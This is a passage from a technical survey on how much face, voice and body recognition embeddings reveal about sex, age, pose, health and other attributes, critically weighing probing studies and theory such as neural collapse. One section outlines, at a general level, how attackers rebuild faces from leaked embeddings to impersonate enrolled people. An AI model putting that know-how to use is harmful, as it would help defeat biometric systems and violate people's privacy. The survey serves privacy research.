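The original survey dealt with this by discarding LFW labels for which the classifier's score was near zero, raising the cut-off until at least nine out of ten images there looked correctly labelled. This removed about half of the labels. It also removed borderline faces from the test, which makes any attribute look easier to read from an embedding and may be why oval face scores 83% on LFW and 63% on CelebA.

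Correlated labels complicate the picture further. Hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a probe could do well on lipstick by detecting sex alone. The counts published by Wu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well. Their 10,136 duplicate images include 4,488 of men and 4,882 with lipstick. If all the lipstick is on women, then guessing "lipstick" for every woman is right for all the wearers and for 4,488 of the 5,254 others, a balanced accuracy of 92.7%. The same calculation works for other attributes that are largely confined to one sex:

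| Attribute | Guessing from sex alone (at most) | FaceNet probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Earrings | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| Heavy makeup | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Moustache | 79.5% | 92.2% |
| Goatee | 79.8% | 93.4% |

The scores for lipstick and earrings are therefore very weak evidence that FaceNet encodes either. The scores for moustaches and goatees are much better evidence, because a probe using only a person's sex would score far below 92%. The scores for eyeglasses and hats are also convincing, since their labels are good and neither is confined to one sex.

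Bad labels explain only part of FaceNet's low score, 74.5%, for whether a mouth is open. Two annotators almost always agree on this attribute, but Wu and colleagues found that 21% of CelebA's "closed" labels and 2% of its "open" labels were wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score about 89%. The remaining 14 points suggest that the embeddings discard some of this information, or at least make it hard to extract.

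So the survey supports the claim that embeddings reveal hair, beards and glasses, but not that they reveal these better than they reveal face shape. Calling hair and beards "changeable" may also be misleading, because a celebrity who is bald in one photograph is usually bald in the others. Baldness therefore helps identify them in a way that an open mouth does not.

*The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports that recognition improved when recognisers were trained to remove attributes unrelated to identity from their embeddings. The paper interprets such gains as a sign that recognisers had been using these attributes as shortcuts.

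### Head pose, image quality and expression

Head pose doesn't indicate who someone is, so it is a cleaner test of whether recognisers keep information they don't need. Parde and colleagues recovered the sideways angle of the head to within 9 degrees. They also predicted whether the face was level or tilted up or down, and were right 77% of the time with one network and 72% with the other. They could tell a still photograph from a video frame 87% and 93% of the time.

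These figures warrant some caution. Most of the faces were roughly level, and the researchers did not report how well always guessing "level" would do. They also split the data by image, so the same people appeared in training and testing, and their pose labels were estimates from another program. But Hill and colleagues, who split their data by person and knew the exact angle of every rendered head, still predicted the angle with errors of 6 to 7 degrees using two networks.

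Results on ordinary photographs can be much worse. In *Self-supervised learning of a facial attribute embedding from video*, a linear probe on VGG-Face, an older face recogniser, estimated the head's sideways angle with an average error of 18 degrees, compared with 11 degrees for a network trained on videos of moving faces.

How much an embedding reveals about pose also depends on the person. Parde and colleagues took 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images each, and tested which of the embedding's 320 numbers differed between the two views. The differences were concentrated in certain people, rather than in certain numbers as they had expected. For one person, 55% of the numbers changed with the view, compared with about 2.5% for George W. Bush and about 10% for the singer Bono, perhaps because his tinted sunglasses are easy to detect from any side. The network was better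 at recognising the people whose embeddings changed least.

The same researchers found that the worst images, such as those with blurred, badly lit or half-hidden faces, had embeddings close to zero, and that image quality rose with distance from zero. The length of a stored embedding can therefore reveal something about the quality of the original photograph without any probe, unless the system has rescaled all embeddings to the same length.

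Evidence on facial expression is more mixed. A linear probe on VGG-Face features distinguished eight expressions with an average AUC of 0.815, almost equal to the 0.82 of a network trained to recognize expressions. But these features came from a layer of 4,096 numbers, many times larger than a typical template. The weaker results for smiling and open mouths from FaceNet and ArcFace suggest that someone with only the templates learns less about expression than someone who can run the network and inspect its inner layers.

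### How embeddings group faces

An attribute can be readable from an embedding without much affecting where the face lies in the embedding space. It may occupy one direction among hundreds, along which the embeddings vary little. To see the overall arrangement, Hill and colleagues projected the embeddings of their 1,400 rendered images onto a two-dimensional map. Men and women occupied separate regions. Within each region, each person's images formed a cluster, which split into two smaller clusters by type of lighting. Within each of those, the images formed a chain ordered by camera angle.

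This nesting shows how a network can recognise people reliably while keeping information about the image. Changes of light and angle move an embedding within a person's cluster but seldom out of it. The researchers then morphed each head towards the average face. When only a quarter of what made a face distinctive was left, many clusters mixed several people, and the faces in each mixed cluster shared the same sex, lighting and camera angle. Image information went from a minor influence to the main one once identity was weak. This might also happen with real photographs of unremarkable faces, though the experiment used only synthetic faces.

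Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study* that some attributes can be recovered without attribute labels. They applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups by nearness, to 128-number embeddings from a widely available face recogniser. With 200 faces and two groups, the algorithm separated dark skin from pale skin almost perfectly. With four groups it also separated men from women, and with eight it separated young from old, though less cleanly. Two groups split the faces by sex only when all the faces had the same skin tone.

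They also clustered photographs of one person at a time. This separated photographs by thick-framed glasses with 97% accuracy, by beards with 96% and by thin-framed glasses with 75%, but did not separate emotions reliably. These tests used at most ten images of each person. The researchers had also picked the faces by hand, in equal numbers, to fit categories such as "old" and "young". The order of skin tone, sex and age therefore applies to balanced sets of clear-cut faces, and could well differ for another mix.

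### How strongly each attribute shapes the space

*AttriBE* (2026), a study of body recognition, points out that probe accuracy cannot determine how much an embedding depends on an attribute. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence using only distances, without training a probe. They used five recognisers, including FaceNet and ArcFace, and cleaned-up CelebA photographs of 1,965 people.

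For each attribute, they compared the distances between people who share it with the distances between people who differ on it, using at most one photograph per person for each value of the attribute. Let $F_{\text{same}}(d)$ be the fraction of matching pairs that lie within distance $d$ of each other, and $F_{\text{diff}}(d)$ the fraction of differing pairs. The influence of the attribute is the largest gap between the two, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

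$$KS = \max_d \left| F_{\text{same}}(d) - F_{\text{diff}}(d) \right|$$

The statistic is near 0 if an attribute has no effect on distances, and 1 if everyone who shares the attribute is closer together than anyone who differs on it. The large majority of attributes had a detectable effect, but all the values were well below 1, so no attribute separates faces into distinct clusters the way identity does. The attributes ranked similarly for FaceNet and ArcFace, and their influence was generally stronger in FaceNet.

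The researchers also used entropy to measure how much each attribute varies between photographs of the same person. An attribute that never changes within a person has an entropy of 0, and one that is present in half of each person's photographs has the maximum. Sex and baldness had low entropy, and smiling had high entropy. Across the 40 attributes, those that varied more within a person tended to shape the embedding space less, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 for the five networks.

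This fits the idea that the recognisers organise faces by whatever stays constant for each person, including hair. But label errors would produce some of the same correlation. A randomly assigned label would vary within each person and have no effect on distances, and the labels for pointy noses are close to random. The analysis would be worth repeating with only the attributes that people can label consistently.

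A second experiment avoided CelebA's labels by using an image generator to change one thing at a time in 40 artificial faces. The generator varied head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression, and the researchers adjusted brightness, hue and image quality directly. A small change in attribute $a$ moves the embedding $e$ in some direction, which they rescaled to a length of 1 and called $v_a(e)$. They then compared this with the direction of movement at nearby embeddings $e'$ of the same face:

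$$\mathcal{E}_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - v_a(e)\cdot v_a(e')\,\right]$$

This "invariance energy" is 0 if a change such as turning the head always moves the embedding in the same direction, and 1 if the directions are unrelated on average. Leroy and colleagues reasoned that if a network has learned to ignore an attribute, changing that attribute will move embeddings in inconsistent directions. To test this, they trained ArcFace and another recogniser, AdaFace, further on faces in which only one attribute varied. The energy for each attribute rose most when that attribute varied in training.

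Head angle and age had the lowest energies, and low-level properties such as lighting and contrast had the highest. FaceNet had lower energies than ArcFace and AdaFace for every attribute. Linear probes also rely on a consistent direction of movement, which may be why head angle is so easy to read from face embeddings.

The result for lighting can be reconciled with that of Hill and colleagues, whose classifier identified the lighting 95% of the time. Their images had only two kinds of lighting, ambient light and a directional spotlight, and a network can respond to such a large difference while treating small changes inconsistently. The energy also doesn't depend on how far an embedding moves, so it doesn't measure how much information about lighting is left.

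### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

An attacker can also try to reconstruct the whole face from an embedding, rather than reading attributes one at a time. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker who has one leaked embedding and doesn't know how the recogniser works, but can submit images to it and see the resulting embeddings. The attacker collects public photographs or generates artificial ones, submits them, and uses the pairs of images and embeddings to train a model that turns embeddings back into faces. They can then present the reconstructed face to the system the embedding came from, or to another system where the victim is enrolled.

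Other attacks search for a matching face by trial and error. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the latest methods produce photo-realistic faces that reliably pass as the victim, and that part of an embedding can be enough. Newer methods include *LBFTI* (2026), which aims for finer facial detail, and *GMoE-FTI* (2026), which aims to be universal.

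*FaceLinkGen* (2026) recovered embeddings from systems designed to protect faces, generated new faces from them, and found that skin colour, age and sex were still visible in the generated faces.

A realistic reconstruction is weaker evidence about the embedding than it looks, because an image generator draws a complete face whether or not the embedding specifies one. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, note that earlier reconstructions made the eyes, nose and mouth blurry and too smooth. They got sharper features by combining the leaked embedding with descriptions of facial features from CLIP. Some of the extra detail therefore comes from outside the embedding, so a reconstructed nose counts as leaked information only if it matches the victim's nose better than a typical nose would.

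The same caution applies to the best evidence against the idea that embeddings favour hair over face shape. Leroy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who reconstructed faces from embeddings and measured which attributes were preserved. They concluded that recognisers prioritise the jawline and facial proportions over expression and head pose. This is consistent with the low scores for smiling and open mouths, but hard to reconcile with the fact that linear probes recover head angle accurately.

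## Voice, body and health information in identity embeddings

Engineers build speaker recognisers much as they build face recognisers, using recordings of thousands of speakers instead of photographs. A good recogniser's output should not depend on the words, the microphone or the room.

Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-Vectors*, tested how well one widely used design does this. An x-vector network cuts a recording into slices of 25 milliseconds and computes 1,500 numbers for each slice, using a few neighbouring slices as context. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers for slice $t$, and there are $T$ slices, the network then takes the mean and standard deviation of each number over the whole recording:

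$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\mu)^2}$$

Another layer compresses these 3,000 numbers into the embedding, called an x-vector. Averaging loses the order of the sounds but keeps how often each one occurs, so an x-vector can still depend on what the speaker said.

The researchers trained the network on 1.09 million recordings of 5,994 celebrities, with speaker names as the only labels. They then probed its embeddings of 2,484 recordings of 62 people from another collection, plus three copies of each recording with music, background speech or noise mixed in. With embeddings of 512 numbers, one probe recognised ten common phrases with an F-score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Another usually estimated a recording's length to within half a second. A third picked the right recording session from over 800 about 45% of the time, and when it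 was wrong, it mostly picked another session with the same speaker.

The phrase score is probably too high. Raj and colleagues tested on 10% of the enlarged collection and don't mention keeping all copies of a recording in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could have recognised a noisy copy of a training recording and given the phrase label it had learned. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a probe that recognised recordings so well should also have identified more than 45% of the sessions.

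They also trained a network on an enlarged set of recordings, half of them with added noise or echoes. Its embeddings revealed less about background noise and recording length, and more about the speaker's sex, which a probe identified correctly almost 99% of the time. Both networks had the same objective, but training on the same speakers with and without noise had evidently led the second network to discard some of the information about noise.

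Identity training also seems to discard some of what varies in a person's speech. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, compared five speaker recognisers with the best layers of 11 speech models trained without speaker labels. Probes classified speech as slow, normal or fast with 67–69% accuracy using the speaker recognisers and 85–88% using the other models. They classified speakers' sex with about 99% accuracy using either kind of model.

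Raj and colleagues' probes detected speaking rate almost perfectly, but only because the researchers had slowed recordings to half speed or sped them up by half. Chiu and colleagues' emotion scores of 90–94% for the speaker recognisers are also less impressive than they look, because at least 84% of the recordings were labelled "neutral" and the emotional ones came from separate collections that a probe might recognise by their sound.

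### Sex, age and accent

ECAPA-TDNN is a later speaker recogniser whose embeddings have 192 numbers. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained probes on its embeddings of celebrities' voices and tested them on 118 other celebrities, using nationality as a stand-in for accent.

| Attribute | Random guessing | Probe, one recording | Probe, all of a speaker's recordings |
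|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age (3 groups) | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Nationality (29 groups) | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession (6 groups) | 42% | 53% | 60% |

The random guesser chooses each answer in proportion to how common it is, which is a weak strategy when one answer dominates. For random guessing to score 71% with three age groups, the largest group must make up about 83% of the test data, so always guessing that group would be at least as accurate as the probe. By the same reasoning, the most common profession could account for up to 63% of the data and the most common nationality for up to 62%. The table is therefore strong evidence that the embeddings reveal sex and reasonable evidence that they reveal nationality, but it doesn't establish that they reveal age or profession.

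An attacker can combine imperfect guesses to help identify someone. Rahman and colleagues found that 32% of 72 speakers had a unique combination of the four predicted attributes, compared with 39% for the true attributes. A far smaller share would be unique in a large population.

A more impressive result for age comes from *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings* (Yang, Thebaud and Dehak, 2025), which reports an average error of 4.94 years on TIMIT, a collection of 630 people reading sentences aloud. The result is not evidence about networks trained to identify people, because WavLM learns from unlabelled speech and the paper did not test ECAPA-TDNN. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites this result but states that probes can predict age with an average error of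 roughly 4.9 years from both WavLM and ECAPA-TDNN embeddings.

In *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition*, Hechmi, Ngo Trong and colleagues (2021) trained an x-vector network on 1,251 celebrities, fitted age predictors to its embeddings of other celebrities, and tested the predictors on a third group. The best predictor was off by 9.8 years on average, while guessing 39 for everyone was off by 12.2. The embeddings therefore reveal a little about age.

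Poor data may partly explain the error, since a network that Hechmi and colleagues trained to predict age directly from audio features was still off by 9.4 years. Yang and colleagues reduced the error to about 5.5 years on recordings of 84 celebrities, so the audio contains more information about age. But WavLM learned from far more speech than the x-vector network did, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training for identity.

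### Sound models that reveal the speaker

In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) examined the reverse problem, whether embeddings from models not trained to recognise speakers reveal who is speaking. A smart speaker that listens for alarms or breaking glass may send embeddings to a server instead of audio, which seems to protect privacy. Chhaglani tested four general sound models on 100 two-second clips of five people. Given one clip of each person, a probe correctly identified the speaker in other clips 72% of the time with CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text, 52% with PANNs, 51% with AST and 43% with YAMNet. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

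The clips came from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves, so the probe may have told the five people apart partly by their microphones or rooms. This shortcut would not work in a household whose members share one smart speaker.

The scores for sex range from 73% for YAMNet to 100% for CLAP, but they add little evidence because the same five people could appear in both training and testing. The audit is good evidence that these embeddings are not anonymous, but five people are too few to rank the models with confidence.

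### What body embeddings reveal

The four body-recognition networks that Metz and colleagues studied were trained on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. Probes could predict sex from the embeddings of people they had not been trained on. One of the networks had first been trained to describe bodies with words such as "feminine", but an otherwise identical network without that training also encoded sex.

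The test for camera angle was easier because it included only two views, people walking towards the camera and people seen from the side. The same people appeared in training and testing, but everyone was filmed from both angles, so recognising a person would not have helped, although recognising a nearly identical frame from the same video might have helped.

Metz and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify which of three image collections a picture came from, even for new people. The embeddings must therefore contain traces of the camera, the setting or the image quality. This is a serious problem for medical studies that record patients in one place and healthy people in another.

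Body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared, is the health-related attribute that one would most expect a body recogniser to encode. It is visible, differs between people and changes slowly, so it helps to recognise someone who has changed clothes. Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, looked for it in three body recognisers, using 704,999 images of 2,077 people. They estimated mutual information with a second network, $T$, which learns to give high scores to real pairs of embedding and attribute and low scores to shuffled pairs:

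$$I(Z;A) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[T(z,a)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(z,a)}\right]$$

Training raises the right-hand side as far as it can, and the result is a lower bound on the information. These are the estimates for the last layer of each recogniser:

| Attribute | DC-Former | SemReID | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Vertical angle | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
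| Sex | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Sideways angle | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that BMI is the most important attribute for recognising people, but they acknowledge that their estimates for different attributes aren't directly comparable. Sex has only two values in these data, so an embedding can carry at most 0.69 units of information about it, while BMI has no such ceiling. The estimates also measure what an embedding encodes, which may differ from what the recogniser uses.

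The researchers also don't describe testing on new people, and each person contributes about 340 images on average. The second network could therefore have learned to recognise the 2,077 people and output a memorised BMI for each. This would also help explain why the estimates for BMI mostly rose during training while those for sideways angle fell, since recognisers get better at identifying people as they train. Body shape probably does allow a rough guess at a stranger's BMI, but the study doesn't show how rough, because it gives no error in BMI points.

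The evidence from faces is also indirect. Siddiqui, Rattani and colleagues (2020), in *AI-based BMI Inference from Facial Images*, predicted BMI from photographs with typical errors of 5 to 6 points on their largest dataset, which has 4,206 faces. Their networks were pretrained to classify everyday objects, so the result doesn't show whether a face recogniser keeps the information about BMI that a photograph contains. They also describe a 2017 study by Kocabey and colleagues, whose predictions from a VGG network's features correlated with actual BMI at 0.65. VGG can refer to an object classifier or a face recogniser, and Siddiqui and colleagues don't specify which one Kocabey and colleagues used. If it was the face recogniser, this is the most direct evidence that identity embeddings reveal body mass.

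Voice embeddings reveal little about height beyond what follows from a person's sex. In *HeightCeleb* (Kacprzak and Kowalczyk, 2024), a simple model fitted to frozen ECAPA-TDNN embeddings predicted the heights of 112 men and 56 women. When it averaged over each person's recordings, it was off by 4.5 cm for men and 4.4 cm for women, compared with 5.3 and 5.2 cm for guessing the average height for the person's sex. The improvement is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but that test treats ten recordings of one person as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

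### Parkinson's disease and other illnesses

Parkinson's disease could plausibly leak into identity embeddings because it affects the voice early, flattening intonation and blurring articulation. Jeancolas, Petrovska-Delacrétaz and colleagues (2021), in *X-Vectors*, recruited 121 recently diagnosed patients and 100 healthy people, all French speakers. To detect the disease, they compared x-vectors with an older method that directly models the spectrum of patients' and healthy people's voices. X-vectors did better on tasks such as free speech, and the gain was largest for women, at 7–15%. Because this figure measures improvement over another classifier, it can't be compared with the 99% accuracy for sex.

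In the studio-quality recordings, differences between rooms could have helped distinguish patients from healthy people. The researchers recorded the patients in clinic rooms, but 51 of the healthy people in their own homes or offices. They subtracted steady background noise to compensate, though x-vectors may well pick up other differences between rooms.

The patients were also older, averaging 63.8 years compared with 59.1 for the healthy people. But ages varied so much within each group that ranking people by age alone would place a random patient above a random healthy person only about 63% of the time. The age difference therefore could not produce a strong result by itself, although it could inflate a weak one.

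The telephone recordings are better evidence because everyone called from their own phone and the average ages differed by less than a year. X-vectors still had an advantage for women. But only 38 women with Parkinson's and 25 without took part by phone. The older method's test groups each contained five healthy women, so one error changed the false alarm rate by 20 percentage points. The researchers repeated the split 40 times, which reduces the effect of chance groupings, but the results still depend on the same 25 healthy women.

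There are similar claims about other illnesses. *Ensemble learning with speaker embeddings in multiple speech task stimuli* uses embeddings from a pretrained speaker recogniser to detect depression, partly because they encode much of what a person says. This could also make the results misleading, since depressed people may answer an interviewer's questions in different words, and a classifier could succeed by picking up the wording. *SAMI*, a phone app for people with head and neck cancer, estimates from x-vectors how severely their speech is impaired. A listener can hear that impairment, so the app's design doesn't imply that x-vectors reveal a hidden diagnosis.

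The evidence on illness is much weaker than the evidence on sex or pose. Several research groups have trained probes that predict sex from different voice networks with about 99% accuracy, including for speakers the probes were not trained on. For head pose, Hill and colleagues rendered the same heads from known angles, so differences between people could not reveal the angle. Researchers cannot record the same person with and without Parkinson's on the same day, so they have to match patients and healthy people for age, room and microphone, and then test the classifier at another hospital.

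A thief might learn little about any one person even from a real signal. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of people with Parkinson's and 20% of people without it. About 1% of people over 60 have the disease, so only about 4% of the people it flags in that age group would have it.

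## Why training for one task leaves other information behind

Some attributes are in a face embedding because they follow from the person's identity, which is the training label. Knowing that a photograph shows Bono, for example, is enough to know the person's sex. Head pose doesn't follow from identity, and it stays in the embedding only because the loss puts little pressure on the network to remove it. Removing pose should therefore not make a recogniser less accurate, while removing sex takes away information that helps it tell people apart.

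### Attributes that follow from the label

A face-recognition encoder has to handle new faces, so it must compute each embedding from visible features such as the brow and jaw. Many of these features differ between men and women, which is why a probe for sex works on people who weren't in its training data. Identifying people doesn't by itself guarantee this. In principle, an encoder could assign each person a randomly chosen point. Its embeddings would identify everyone perfectly, and anyone with a list of names and sexes could look up a person's sex, but a probe would fail on people it wasn't trained on.

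Everyday attributes contain a lot of information about identity. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* describes classifiers that received only 19 yes-or-no labels for each of two photographs, without the images. They correctly judged whether the photographs showed the same person 85.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With labels for hair alone, accuracy was 79.8%.

These scores are probably inflated, because labels for hats and earrings alone gave 75.1%. A single attribute that split the population evenly and never changed within a person would score exactly 75%, and hats and earrings are surely less reliable than that. The choice of pairs may have raised every classifier's score, so hair's lead over the other groups is better evidence than its score.

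An attribute can also be hard to read from a network even though the label determines it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify generated images in which each shape always had its own colour, so either feature was enough for the task. Colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained networks, but shape was much less so, and in some layers it was less readable than before training. Training favoured whichever feature had been easier to read at the start. A face recogniser may likewise represent a useful attribute poorly if easier ones are enough to identify faces.

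### Attributes that the loss ignores

For pose, a toy example is enough to show the problem. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that a recogniser sends two photographs of one woman to $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$. The second number records which way she is facing. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-0.1)}{10^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{99.99}{100.01} \approx 0.9998$$

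The embeddings of the woman's two poses are 1.1 degrees apart. With ArcFace's usual scale and margin, the woman's own direction as the first axis, and a single rival identity 65 degrees away, the loss is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. Deleting pose altogether would lower it to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which is practically no improvement. Yet a linear probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate identifies her pose without a single error. The coordinate's small size doesn't matter because the probe can give it a large weight.

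Noise makes pose harder to recover. If the system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both numbers, the best possible probe for pose is right 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it is right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the system would still confuse the woman with her rival less than once in ten million attempts. If the noise is present during training, the network also has to enlarge the signals it needs for its task, but enlarging pose does not reduce the loss.

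Adding noise hides pose so well here because pose differences are a hundred times smaller than identity differences. Real embeddings of the same person vary more. ArcFace's are on average 28 degrees from the centre of that person's embeddings, and noise strong enough to hide differences of that size would also damage recognition.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a general version. They define a nuisance $n$ as anything that affects the input $x$ but is statistically independent of the label $y$. They call an embedding $z$ sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label. For any sufficient embedding,

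$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The right-hand side is the embedding's surplus, meaning whatever it carries about the photograph beyond what the task requires. With 1,024 equally common people, identity takes 10 bits. If the embedding carries 12 bits about the photograph, at most 2 of them can concern pose, lighting and every other nuisance together. Achille and Soatto also proved that some nuisance fills nearly all of the surplus, so a sufficient embedding ignores every nuisance only if it has almost no surplus.

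The ordinary loss does not penalise a network for keeping information the task doesn't need, and a representation of 512 precise numbers has room for a great deal of it. Adding a penalty $\beta I(z;x)$ to the loss discourages this, where $I(z;x)$ is the mutual information between the representation $z$ and the input $x$. Adding noise or a narrow layer to the network also limits how much information can get through.

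Many real attributes fit neither description exactly. Hair colour helps identify a person, but it can change between photographs, so the label only partly determines it.

### How a layer can lose information and become easier to read

The data processing inequality says that computation cannot add information about anything. If layer $z_2$ is computed only from layer $z_1$, and $z_1$ only from the input $x$, then for any attribute $A$

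$$I(A;z_2) \le I(A;z_1) \le I(A;x)$$

Probes often still do better on later layers, because a layer can lose information while making an attribute easier to read. Suppose an early layer contains two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the attribute is whether they are equal. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. If the next layer computes $|u+v|$, which is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, a linear probe can read the attribute perfectly. But that layer has lost half of the original information, since $|u+v|$ doesn't show whether $u$ was positive.

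Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. The probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. In Xu and colleagues' terms, successive layers made more of the information usable by a linear observer.

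The same process makes other information harder to recover. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild each layer's input from its output, one small patch at a time, in nine image classifiers. Among layers that process more than one position at a time, the decoder explained nearly all of the variation in the first layer's input. At the last layer, it explained only 10% to 40% in seven of the nine networks.

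Most of this decline followed from how much each layer compresses its input into fewer numbers. Trained layers preserved more of their input than layers with random weights in some networks, and less in others. So when an attribute is missing from the final embedding, the cause may be the network's design as much as its training objective.

### Pose, sex and age in two face recognisers

Dhar and colleagues tracked information about pose, sex and age through two face recognisers, from layer to layer and over the course of training. Network A was a ResNet-101 and Network B was an Inception-ResNet v2, both standard designs for image recognition. Both learned from the same combined collection of faces, labelled only by identity. The test images came from IJB-C, which contains 31,334 photographs and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people. A separate network estimated each face's pose, sex and age,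 and the researchers treated its estimates as correct.

To estimate mutual information, they used the lower bound that Pal and colleagues later applied to bodies. They trained the estimating network 16 times for each measurement and averaged the results. They also trained linear probes to predict the sideways angle of the head. These are the results for Network A:

| Layer | Estimated information about sideways angle | Error of a linear probe |
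|---|---|---|
| Seventh block | 1.36 | 11.42° |
| Ninth block | 1.48 | 8.64° |
| Last pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57° |
| Final layer | 0.59 | 11.65° |

Between the ninth block and the final layer, the estimate fell by 60%, while the probe's error rose by only three degrees. Between the pooling layer and the final layer, the estimate halved and the error barely changed. The researchers stress that the error is lowest where the estimate is highest, and highest where the estimate is lowest. This is true, but it makes the two measures sound more alike than they are.

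Neither measure is well suited to comparing layers. In the two blocks, the researchers examined only a small random sample of channels, 11 of 1,024 in one and 42 of 2,048 in the other, so the figures there probably understate what the layers contain. The linear probes were trained on only 3,000 images. They had over 2,000 inputs at the first three layers but 512 at the last, which made them more likely to overfit at the earlier layers. Overfitting would raise the error there and hide some of the real loss of pose information.

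The comparison over time avoids both problems because it uses only the final layer. It shows that Network A steadily lost information about pose as it got better at recognising people. The network's estimate for pose fell from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.68 after 100,000 and 0.59 after 200,000, while the probe's error rose from 9.40 degrees to 11.27 and then 11.65.

The estimate for age changed much less. It was 1.22 after 50,000 steps, 1.39 after 100,000 and 1.19 after 200,000, and the probe was off by about eight years throughout. Information about sex declined slightly from an early peak. Network B followed the same sequence, but its peaks came somewhat later.

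As the two causes predict, information about pose, which doesn't follow from identity, fell fastest, while information about sex, which does, mostly stayed. Age fits this pattern too, even though it changes over a person's life. Dhar and colleagues point out that most of IJB-C's images were taken over a short period, so a person's age in them nearly follows from their identity. They add that age has more possible values than sex, which also raises the estimate for age.

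The paper's claim that training makes the embedding "almost agnostic to pose variance" goes too far. The paper doesn't report the error for a probe that always guesses the average angle, so the reported error of 11.65 degrees is hard to judge. Hill and colleagues recovered head angle from other recognisers with errors about half that size.

### Where the leftover information comes from

A network can encode an attribute without having learned it, as the untrained X-ray network showed. Hermann and Lampinen drew large letters made up of many copies of a smaller letter and passed the images through an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

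Training the network to name one of the letters made that letter easier to decode from the network. The other letter became harder to decode than it had been before training, though accuracy stayed above chance. The same happened with shapes, colours and textures. Training for one task evidently strengthens the information that task requires and removes some of the rest.

Partial removal also occurs in models of human vision. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) reports that information about irrelevant features first rose and then fell from shallow to deep layers. The paper argues that we should expect incomplete suppression, because irrelevant features also influence people's behaviour in the same task.

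### Neural collapse

Training for long enough can remove nearly all the differences in how a network represents training images that share a label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three network designs on seven image collections, and kept going after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The loss can still fall at that stage because the network can become more confident in answers that are already right.

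Let $h$ be the embedding of a training image and $\mu_c$ the average embedding of its class $c$. The variation within classes is

$$\Sigma_W = \text{average of } (h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$$

As training continued, the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ shrank towards zero, so the representations of all the images in a class approached a single point. The class averages also moved to equal distances from their common centre. The angles between them, measured from that centre, became equal, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two of $C$ classes. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse.

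Neural collapse removes nuisance attributes but leaves attributes that follow from the label. A face recogniser that collapsed completely would map every training photograph of a person to the same point, losing the pose in each one. A linear probe could still recover each person's sex, or any other fact about them, because it can divide these points into any two groups.

Large face recognisers cannot reach the full arrangement anyway, because it requires almost as many numbers as there are classes. Hill and colleagues' network used 512 numbers to distinguish 58,020 people. Some people's averages must therefore lie closer together than others, so similar-looking people can share a region.

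Sources disagree about how much information collapse destroys in practice. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that supervised classification causes a severe loss of information that other tasks would need. But the theory behind exact collapse mostly treats each embedding as a free variable, as though the network could place any image anywhere. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that practical networks usually show reduced variation within classes but don't reach exact collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) likewise found that training with the ordinary softmax loss left a lot of variation within classes.

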